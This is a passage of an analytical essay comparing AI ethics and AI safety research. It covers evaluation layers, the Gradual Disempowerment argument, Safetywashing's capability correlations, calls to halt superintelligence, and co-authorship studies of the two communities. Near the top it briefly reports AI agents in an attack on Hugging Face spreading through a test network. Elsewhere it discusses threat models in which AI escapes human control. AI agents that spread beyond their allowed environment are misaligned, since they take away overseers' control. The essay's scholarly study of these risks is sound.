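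Misinformation can be evaluated at three layers. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe these statements, which depends on the reader and on whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the systemic impact layer, they ask what happens to public trust when millions of people use such models, and whether people have fact-checkers and reliable sources to turn to. A model that does badly at the capability layer may do little damage where readers are wary, while a fairly accurate one may do more because people stop checking it.

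Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found most of them at the capability layer. Three quarters tested only text, and none tested video. They counted 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, a well-covered subject, but found little on age, religion, disability or social class.

Weidinger and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to observe a system's direct effects on society until people are using it. Technical researchers can object that this is too late if the harm cannot be reversed. Weidinger and colleagues suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies, which help more with job losses than with unprecedented events. They also acknowledge that studying real users closely costs far more than running an automated test, so developers will be tempted to run only the tests. They propose that developers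 would be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build products on the models would study users, and governments and other outside bodies would watch for wider effects.

The attack on Hugging Face fits neither approach perfectly. The agents had no ordinary user whose reactions researchers could study, so testing the model's own tendencies was the natural way to catch the problem. But how far the agents got also depended on how well the test network was isolated and how quickly people noticed, and a test of the model alone would not have measured either.

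Other researchers have since taken up the layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why people disagree when labelling training text, uses them to argue that evaluation has to look beyond the model. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) similarly criticises benchmarks that treat models as isolated predictors, and calls for evaluation that tracks how machines, societies and people shape one another's values. Her own benchmark compares a model's answers with World Values Survey responses from many countries. On a question about having gay neighbours, the answers of the model she tested were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands.

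This makes it harder to call a model "aligned" without saying with whom. But the benchmark still tests a model's answers to questions with no users present, so it belongs to what Weidinger and colleagues call the capability layer.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start with society in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whereas the approaches described so far start with an AI system and work outwards. They belong more clearly to AI safety than Lazar and Nelson do, and one of them, David Krueger, also co-wrote "ARCHES". They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever seized power and every system did what its owner asked.

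Their argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states now serve human wants fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems need people to run them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so firms have to employ people and please them. A government needs taxpayers, officials to apply its laws, and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

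If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, people will no longer be needed for it and will lose much of their power to insist on anything. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may also pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did. The systems also affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby against laws that would protect them, and a public that gets its news and companionship from AI may not object. Eventually, people could be unable to secure even their basic needs.

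A hypothetical example shows how obedient systems could produce this. Ten firms each pay their staff 100 a month, and the staff spend their wages evenly across all ten. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves 100 and loses 10 in sales, so an AI adviser perfectly aligned with the firm's owner will recommend it. If all ten firms take the advice, each saves 100 and loses 100, so the owners gain nothing and the workers lose their income. Each adviser has worked as intended, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would find no fault to repair.

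The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. A state could tax the firms and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and limiting what AI may own or decide. They also propose research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a society of people and machines responsive to human values. They call for help from economics, political science, sociology and anthropology, and concede that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

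A technical safety researcher could reply that aligned systems would make the problem much easier, because people could ask them to forecast the loss of influence and negotiate agreements that prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and such delegates would be dangerous unless researchers had first solved alignment in the narrow sense. This is a good argument for doing the technical work, but it doesn't show that the work would be sufficient. In the case of the ten firms, the advisers could recommend a joint agreement, but each owner would still do best by breaking it while the other nine kept it.

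The evidence is the weaker part of the argument. The figures on wages and consumption show how much today's economy depends on people, but not how institutions would behave without that dependence, because, as Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has ever seen that happen. Oil states are only a partial guide because their rulers still need soldiers and officials.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the argument from the other direction, as not sociological enough. He groups it with Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating risks and calls both technologically deterministic, because in both technology drives events and society mostly yields. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Yet people organise, join movements and fight over new technology, and they react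 to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička therefore thinks that fear of powerful AI might disrupt society before powerful AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička's criticism is fair about the early stages, when people still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike, and when a backlash would be most effective. It is less fair about the later stages, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and argue that a state with automated police and surveillance could suppress both. Jedlička doesn't show that a backlash would come in time, or that it would help. But his paper repeats the divide within sociotechnical research, since Kulveit and colleagues are sociotechnical compared with someone who tests a single model, but technological determinists compared with a sociologist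 of conflict.

### What the word asks of a researcher

"Sociotechnical" sends researchers in different directions, depending on who uses it.

| | Selbst and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study besides the model | The institution that uses it and the people it judges | Users, then society, the economy and the environment | The economy, culture and the state |
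| Useful evidence | Close study of one setting | Experiments with users, surveys and forecasts | Economic and political indicators, historical comparison |
| Who stands to lose | Groups that the system treats unfairly | Users, particular groups and the public | Humanity as a whole |
| What to do | Include the people affected in the design | Test at all three layers | Measure and protect human influence |

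These critics all accuse colleagues of treating the model as the whole problem and taking a good result there as proof that all is well outside it. The technical researchers also give similar replies, that they can solve a narrow problem and that the wider one is too vague to test. The arguments are directly linked, since Weidinger and colleagues cite both Selbst's paper and Lazar and Nelson's editorial for the gap they want to close. In 2024, Critch complained that safety research lacked a social model. That complaint and *Gradual Disempowerment* show that members of AI safety make the same accusation against their own side. The opposition between technical and sociotechnical research therefore recurs inside both communities, more clearly than the one between near-term and long-term risk does.

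The evidence that the two sociotechnical wings resemble each other is mixed. Weidinger and colleagues would fit into either community, and they say their framework accommodates the concerns of both. That is partly because Weidinger was already publishing at FAccT, so her paper may show AI ethics extending into safety more than safety moving towards ethics. The work of Kulveit and colleagues resembles AI ethics much less. Their review of earlier work covers Bostrom, Critch and several economists, but no research on fairness. By an "aligned" society they mean one that gives people what they want, and they set aside whether it is just. They also note that the existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a small group of people, which many in AI ethics would regard as the main problem, but they turn instead to the possibility that power passes from people to machines.

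Sociotechnical researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety would both insist on studying the judge in the COMPAS case as well as the program, but they would have different concerns. Someone following Selbst and colleagues would worry about her discretion, because she may trust the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. Kulveit and colleagues count the discretion of judges and officials among the things that keep a state responsive to the people it governs, and they worry that courts could stop needing human judges.

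## Engineering and critical research

Engineering researchers want to build and repair AI systems, while critical researchers question whether anyone should build them and for whose benefit. This difference in aims is separate from the difference between technical and sociotechnical research, which is about what researchers study. The two can look the same because engineering researchers often study models and critical researchers often study institutions, but a researcher with either aim can study either subject.

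A researcher can study institutions to repair a model. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) discusses a program that American health systems used to estimate which patients were most at risk. The program used spending on a patient's care to judge how ill the patient was. Black patients had more trouble getting care and spent less on it, so the program rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered this in 2019, had to look at who gets medical care in the United States, but they wanted the program to work. They changed what it predicted and reported that this cut the bias by 84 percent.

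A researcher can also study a model to argue that it should not exist. In 2016 two computer scientists in Shanghai claimed that their classifier could identify convicted criminals from photographs of faces with nearly 90 percent accuracy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov responded in "Physiognomy's New Clothes" (2017), pointing out that in the published examples the law-abiding men wore white collars and seemed to smile slightly, while the criminals frowned. They objected to this kind of software altogether, arguing that it revives an old pseudoscience and makes it look objective.

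### Agre and the demand for a better program

Critics inside AI encountered this opposition before either community existed. "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (Agre, 1997) describes how Agre tried to reform the field as a doctoral student at MIT in the 1980s. AI researchers then explained almost all purposeful behaviour as planning, in which a mind works out a sequence of actions and then carries it out. Agre filled notebooks with episodes from his own life, such as washing the dishes, and came to believe that people mostly improvise in surroundings they know well. When he explained this to his colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they replied that if his idea was good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's.

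Agre gives three reasons why this demand was wrong. If every paper has to present a new working system, many valuable criticisms never appear. AI researchers also made scientific claims about knowledge and learning, but when someone disputed those claims, the researchers fell back on engineering standards, where only performance counts. Finally, the field used its terms too loosely for anyone to express disagreement with them. "Planning" had a narrow meaning inside a program and a very wide one in talk about people, so a critic who built something different would be told it was really a planner.

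Agre and his fellow student David Chapman built a program anyway, called Pengi, which played a video game without planning its moves in advance. Agre later realised that Pengi still viewed its world from above, like the conventional programs it was meant to replace, and he stopped believing in a clean break from conventional AI. He advised researchers to keep building and to treat each failure as a clue to a mistaken assumption. This would take what he calls a "split identity", divided between design and critique. By then he had become a social scientist, and he doubted that he would follow this path himself. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, thinks Agre's lasting contribution was to push technical researchers to reflect on their own practice, more than any new kind of AI.

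Agre acknowledges that his chapter is one dissident's memoir. But people in AI ethics and AI safety who object to a whole line of work still get the same reply, that they should propose a fix.

### Repair and refusal in AI ethics

The engineering wing of AI ethics has produced many fixes. In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, free software for measuring and reducing a model's unequal treatment of groups. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different people. In "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" (2020), Raji, Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues argued for auditors inside companies. Employees can test a product while there is still time to change or cancel it, whereas outsiders usually have to wait until its release. Gebru and Mitchell both worked at Google when the paper was published, and both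 had left just over a year later.

Other researchers refuse to take part. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues declined to build an algorithm because they thought it would reinforce injustice in the prison system. In "Studying Up" (2020), they made a risk score for judges, which estimated how likely a judge was to jail someone before trial by setting bail the person could not pay. They wanted readers to ask why risk scores always rate defendants. The same year, more than 2,000 people signed a letter titled "Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline", which asked publishers to stop printing research that claims to predict criminality. The word "abolish" comes from the prison abolition movement, whose members believe that a fairer risk score can do harm by making an unjust institution easier to defend.

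In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 of the 535 papers published at the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2021, reading the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each. They classed a paper as concrete if it dealt with an existing application or particular people, and as abstract if it treated fairness mainly as mathematics or through thought experiments. They also graded how seriously each paper treated a system's unequal effects on different groups.

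| Share of papers | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 41% | 59% |
| No mention of unequal effects | 61% | 29% |
| Medium or strong attention to unequal effects | 12% | 37% |

Across all four years, 71 percent of the papers ignored unequal effects or only touched on them. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the field's attention to marginalised people was shallow, though improving. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites another four-year analysis of FAccT, which found that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance.

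These counts are now out of date, and they measure the critical wing only indirectly. An audit like "Gender Shades" is concrete and names the groups affected, yet companies can use it to repair their products. Two annotators read 91 percent of the papers and agreed almost perfectly, so they applied the scheme consistently, but the scheme contains a view of what good research is. For example, one paper graded "inadequate" described a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to prepare social services for people likely to be arrested again. An engineer could call that a humane use of prediction. Birhane and colleagues objected that its designers had hardly considered how the system would look to the people it scored, or the racism of the institution it served.

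They made the same objection to research on COMPAS. Many papers used ProPublica's data to make predictions of reoffending fairer, but few asked whether better predictions would leave marginalised groups worse off. In their view, constantly improving the predictions helps keep a punitive system going and puts the question of how to help people after release outside AI ethics. They also warned that "debiasing" a dataset can create the illusion that the problem is solved. They were not against all tools, since one of the papers they praised presented a toolkit for auditing AI, whose designers had worked with community organisers.

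Ratti thinks much of the quarrel comes from judging one kind of work by the aims of another. He distinguishes three kinds of AI ethics. "Ethics and AI" compares what a system does with existing values, such as human rights. "Ethics in AI" builds values into the data and the model, and includes technical fixes for bias and privacy. "Ethics of AI" studies how systems and shared practices like medicine or teaching change each other. Critics often complain that ethical principles are too vague for developers to apply. Ratti replies that principles, unlike rules, are for people to weigh, and that each community has to work out its own standards from them, as it does with a constitution. He also thinks it unfair to expect engineers to justify the values they build in, which is the job of people in "ethics and AI".

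If Ratti is right, the opposition between engineering and critical research is partly a division of labour, in which some people decide which uses are acceptable and others build systems for those uses. This works when those who decide have real power, as with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some uses. Ratti recognises that it works badly inside a company, where ethics staff have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits, and he mentions what happened to Gebru's team at Google. People whose objections have no effect will not be satisfied with this division of labour.

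*Abstracted Away* also describes the experience of Raman and colleagues as junior researchers. Early in their graduate studies, they learned that armies were using computer vision, and read a paper tracing how academic work on it ends up in surveillance. When they asked senior researchers how to go on, the researchers advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology. They took this to mean that someone would build it anyway and that their task was to make it slightly better. Some also warned them against becoming the "ethics person" in a lab, since colleagues might then stop taking their technical skills seriously. They eventually found like-minded people in a reading group based at Stanford's school of education, where one of them led a discussion of Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL.

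The students' account leaves out their mentors' side and any details that could identify people, so readers can't check how typical the advice was. But it does show why someone with doubts about a technology may end up improving it. A student needs publications and a supervisor, and both are easier to get by improving a model than by arguing against it.

Data scientists have a similar but broader dispute between atomists and holists, who also appear in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's essay. Atomists believe that facts and values are separate, and that scientists should solve puzzles while others decide how to use the results. Holists believe that facts and values are inseparable, and that data scientists are stewards acting for society. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) examines this dispute in the fight over ethics reviews at AI conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS,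 a leading machine learning conference, began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Greene and colleagues describe one of themselves as mostly holist, one as mostly atomist and one as in between.

The atomists have some good arguments. A reviewer may reject a paper that explains a language model because the model is biased, even though the explanation revealed the bias. Early restrictions may also stop ideas that would later prove useful. Fruit, a chess program released as open source in 2004, was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers developed its ideas into programs that people can hardly ever beat.

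However, a fairness engineer can be a builder and also a holist who believes that every dataset reflects someone's values. A strict atomist, who thinks ethics is somebody else's business, is unlikely to work in AI ethics. Greene and colleagues therefore describe a dispute more between AI ethics and the rest of data science than within AI ethics. Birhane and colleagues give better evidence of a split within AI ethics, because they presented their criticism of FAccT at FAccT itself.

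### Alignment work and its critics in AI safety

Many AI safety engineers work for the companies that build the most capable models. They have a standard technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its ordinary GPT-3 model, which was more than a hundred times larger. Critics of alignment research worry because it can make products much better, as it did here.

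In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ask whether safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, work at the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on AI extinction risk, so this criticism comes from within the AI safety community.

They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduced the 12 results to one capability score per model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

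ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so anyone who knew the capability scores could have guessed the result. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, Σd² is 14 and the correlation is 0.3, so the test is measuring something other than capability. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

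Two common alignment tests correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions as people would, had a correlation of 0.79, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had one of 0.62. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure the alignment tests were about as close to capability as capability tests are. The amount of computing power used in training predicted both results almost equally well, so a company could raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model.

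The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and its result is narrower than its title suggests. A correlation across finished models does not show whether a particular method made any one of them safer. People preferred OpenAI's smaller model to a much larger one, so size alone does not determine preference. Once every developer uses the same method, though, the remaining differences may well come mostly from capability. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation does not make a test good. Their main point still holds, because safety researchers should add something that would not have come from bigger models anyway.

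This is close to Birhane and colleagues' warning about debiasing, since in both cases a company can use a better number to claim that it has dealt with a problem. As a remedy, Birhane and colleagues want researchers to start from the experience of the people harmed. Ren and colleagues criticize the laboratories' tests but still have engineering aims, and they want new safety benchmarks to report their correlation with capability.

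Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow a model more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, but nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them from those numbers. Evolution "trained" people to seek energy-rich food, but they invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might depart from its training in equally unforeseen ways, and people would not get a second attempt. The book compares current alignment research to alchemy and calls for an international ban with close monitoring of AI chips. It suggests making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision.

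PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants something milder, a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until researchers know how to build them safely and people can keep them under democratic control. Its members are mostly campaigners, so their views are weaker evidence of a split among researchers than those of Yudkowsky, who helped found the field and now rejects most of its plans.

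Yudkowsky and Soares also show that the opposition between engineering and critical research does not always match the one between technical and sociotechnical research. Their argument is technical, about how training shapes a model, but their aim is to stop construction. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, is a sociotechnical paper that looks for ways to keep society working. The two oppositions seem more closely tied in AI ethics, where people who refuse to build a system usually refuse because of the institution that would use it.

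### What people at the laboratories reply

Anthropic gave the usual defence of building large models for safety research in "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023). It argued that large models behave in ways that small ones do not, so researchers who want to make advanced systems safe need to work with them, and only a few organisations can afford to train them. Anthropic also expected other companies to keep building these models regardless of what it did, and thought it better to have cautious developers among the leaders. It admitted that this might speed up the race.

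Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, answered the complaint about human feedback in a 2023 post, "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He accepted that the technique had probably brought some commercial progress forward, but thought the effect was fairly small because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. He saw the technique as a simple first step that researchers needed to take before they could work on supervising systems smarter than themselves.

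The argument about access is strong, and Raji and colleagues had made much the same argument for auditors inside companies. The argument that others will build anyway is weaker, because every laboratory can make it about the others, and it gives none of them a reason to continue if they could all stop together. So the reply is a fair defence of one company's decision, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who are asking governments to stop everyone at once.

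Employees also need enough influence to make their presence worthwhile. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure resembles Gebru's in some ways, as both had tried to restrain a company from inside. But Gebru founded an independent institute, while Leike still believed in working at an AI developer and joined Anthropic.

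### Whether refusal and stopping have the same grounds

Critics in both communities reject the advice to make a better version, but for different reasons. If someone solved alignment, so that every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for a ban. Abolitionists would still oppose a prison's software because they object to the purpose it serves, and a tool that serves an unjust owner perfectly may be worse than one that often fails.

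If courts, police forces and companies became just and answered to the people they affect, there would be much less reason to refuse to build a risk score. But the case against superintelligence would hardly change, since a fair and democratic government could lose control of such a system too.

The two sides' reasons overlap in places. PauseAI's demand for democratic control concerns power as well as safety. Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can test a system meant to do everything is about whether engineers can make it safe, and Yudkowsky could accept much of it. Still, the ethics side objects mainly to injustice and the safety side mainly to systems that can't be controlled, so they make different demands.

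| | Refusal in AI ethics | Stopping in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | The system strengthens unjust institutions | Nobody can control what the system will do |
| Target | Particular uses, such as criminal risk scores | Training of the most powerful general systems |
| Who has to act | A researcher, a publisher or a city can act alone | Nearly all governments together |
| When building may resume | Often never | When researchers can show that it is safe |

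A limit on computing power would not affect COMPAS, since a program like that runs on an ordinary computer, and a ban on criminal risk scores would not prevent superintelligence. The difference in who has to act matters even more. When San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, its residents gained some protection whatever other cities did. A country that gives up superintelligence alone gains little if another country builds it, so the argument that someone else will build it is stronger in AI safety. The argument also has some force against refusing to work on risk scores, since a county can find another supplier, but a researcher who refuses at least keeps her own work from being used in the county's jail.

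The same argument over whether to build therefore recurs within both communities, as Abbott's theory predicts. Engineers on the two sides resemble each other more than the critics do, because they share methods and reasons for working inside companies. The critics mainly share objections, which may be enough for them to sign the same open letter but not to agree on what a law should say.

Critics in AI ethics and people who want to stop AI on safety grounds also differ over industry money. Many of the critics think it compromises research whatever the researcher's intentions. "The Grey Hoodie Project", a 2021 AIES paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and reported that more than half of the AI professors whose funding could be traced at four universities had taken money from technology companies.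 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021, after the company parted with Gebru and Mitchell. Those who want to stop AI object more to what the laboratories build than to where the money comes from. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has donated to Yudkowsky and Soares's institute and also led an early round of investment in Anthropic. A critic in AI ethics would probably call that a conflict of interest, while Tallinn could say that he was supporting two ways of reducing the same risk.

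Agre's career offers evidence for both sides. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years at MIT, and its money and later the Pentagon's supported him through many months of reading philosophy and literary theory. Neither funder told him what to conclude, and both tolerated his criticism of AI, but they took up only the part they could use. He thought the paper on Pengi became popular partly because the military had begun to want robots that could act on a battlefield without a fixed plan.

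## How far apart the two communities are when measured

Two studies have measured the distance between AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether papers from one community discuss the other. Both report a wide gap, though its size depends heavily on how they assigned people or papers to each side.

### Who writes with whom

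Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of those papers, and kept the 6,442 that were mainly about safety or ethics.

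Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords. A score of 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. An author's score combines the scores of her papers. To build the network, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1 percent of the links join members of the same community, compared with about half if the two groups mixed at random.

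The keywords identify a paper's subject better than its authors' community. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and their ethics list includes "hate speech" and "copyright". Someone who builds a hate speech filter therefore counts as an ethics researcher even if she has never been to FAccT. Only 1,349 of the papers came from FAccT and AIES, so more than half of the 2,959 pure ethics papers came from other conferences.

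Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The keywords identified 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. Because of these false positives, they added the language model, whose judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 120 papers. However, they used the model only to decide which papers to keep in the collection, and still used the keywords to classify each paper as safety or ethics.

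### What the 83 percent counts

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of the links involving a safety author lead to another safety author, and that the matching figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. The overall figure of about 83 percent is higher than both because a link that crosses the divide counts once in the overall total but counts against each community separately. Out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross the divide. Safety authors therefore have 47 internal links out of 64, or 73 percent, and ethics authors have 36 out of 53, or 68 percent. The overall figure makes the divide look widest, although more than a quarter of the links involving a safety author lead to an ethics author.

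Of the 4,564 authors, 27.0 percent are pure safety, 22.0 percent are pure ethics, and 51.0 percent are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but their definitions rule this out. A pure safety author cannot have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors alone would therefore have to be 100 percent. The links that cross the divide must involve mixed authors who were counted on one side or the other, and Roytburg and Miller's description of their method gives no rule for assigning them.

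The labels also depend partly on the links. Two people who have written all their papers together always have the same score, whatever they think of the other community. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random, and found the real one far more divided than chance would explain. But shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers on the labels, so this comparison can't separate a preference for one's own community from an effect of the scoring. A fairer test would label each author only by the papers she wrote without the co-author in question.

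About 9 percent of people with a single paper in the collection are mixed, roughly the same as the share of mixed papers, compared with 51 percent of people with two or more. Many researchers who keep publishing evidently touch on both subjects eventually, much as Abbott would expect of people who choose their position afresh in each project. The 51 percent is a generous count, however, because it includes any author with even one match on each side, such as nineteen for safety and one for ethics.

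Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, which links papers that share an author. Homophily is lower in this network, at 71.2 percent overall, and only 46.5 percent of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers. They attribute the difference to a small number of "bridge" authors who write one paper on each subject. This is hard to reconcile with their own count of mixed authors, which suggests that writing on both subjects is fairly common. But some of these links do depend on prolific authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected part of the network, in steps of up to 400, the figure for safety papers rose from 46.5 to 62.0 percent, while the figure for ethics papers fell slightly.

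### Steps between authors, and the people in the middle

Co-authorship is another measure of distance. Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two who share a co-author are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5 percent if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Their preprint also gives the figures for pairs within each community.

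| Within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a given safety author than a given fellow ethics author. The share of ethics pairs connected at that distance is also well below the 21.5 percent expected by chance. So the communities are far apart partly because ethics authors are far from everyone, including one another. AI safety is more tightly knit, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' description. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-community figure with the average of the two internal figures. By that measure, the communities are significantly separate at three and five steps but not at seven.

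Roytburg and Miller also found that 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the communities run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people. They conclude that contact between the communities depends on a handful of individuals. The table compares the real network with two random ones, one that keeps the links but shuffles the labels, and another that keeps each author's number of links but changes their partners.

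| Share of cross-community paths through | Real network | Shuffled labels | New partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

Even when the safety and ethics labels are arbitrary, 52.9 percent of the paths between the two groups run through the top 1 percent of authors. These few dozen people have written with so many others that they would connect almost any two groups in the network. The actual division between safety and ethics raises their share by about five percentage points.

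The evidence that these connections are fragile is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the random ones when the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but their figures don't support this. The share carried by the top 1 percent drops to zero in all three networks, and the share carried by the top 5 percent holds up better in the real network than in either random one.

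### Whether papers discuss the other community

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper to a community based on its source, which avoids the problems with keywords. The revised version of their study covers 3,555 papers.

A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, measures how directly a paper deals with the other community's positions, whether or not it agrees with them. An ethics paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback scores 1 on engagement if it never mentions AI safety as a field. The second, integration, measures how far a paper combines both communities' concerns in one framework. A paper that discusses AI safety at length only to discredit it scores high on engagement and low on integration.

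High and low scores combine into four modes. The 3,373 disengaged papers, 95.4 percent of the total, are low on both.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |

Radical confrontation is about four times as common in AI ethics papers (1.48 percent) as in AI safety papers (0.34 percent), and nearly two thirds of the bridging papers come from AI safety. These figures don't establish that safety researchers are more conciliatory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blogs, where safety researchers often argue, while some critics in AI ethics publish their attacks at FAccT. The paper's list of safety organisations also includes several philosophy and governance institutes, whose staff have more reason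 to write about the other community than researchers who test image classifiers.

"Compartmentalized coexistence" is a slightly unfair name for 72 papers that combine the concerns of both communities. They are in this group because they don't discuss the other community as such. Together with the bridging papers, they bring the number of papers that combine the two sets of concerns to 131, or 3.7 percent.

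To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared its scores with an independent human judgement on 272 papers. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each call 90 percent of papers disengaged. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82 percent of papers, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 94 percent, kappa is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. The study's final kappa values were 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, up from 0.48 and 0.38 in the first round.

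That agreement is good enough to show that most papers ignore the other community. The results for the rare modes, and any comparisons between those small groups, are less reliable. If the model misclassified 1 percent of the disengaged papers as bridging, it would add 34 false cases to a group of 59.

The 95.4 percent figure also has no baseline for comparison, because nobody has measured how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other. Some papers, such as one on wrongly labelled training data, have no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Papers that don't discuss the other field can still cover the same subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies separately for each community, then categorised papers using both lists. Even among disengaged papers, 17 percent of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28 percent of those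 assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list.

### Change from year to year

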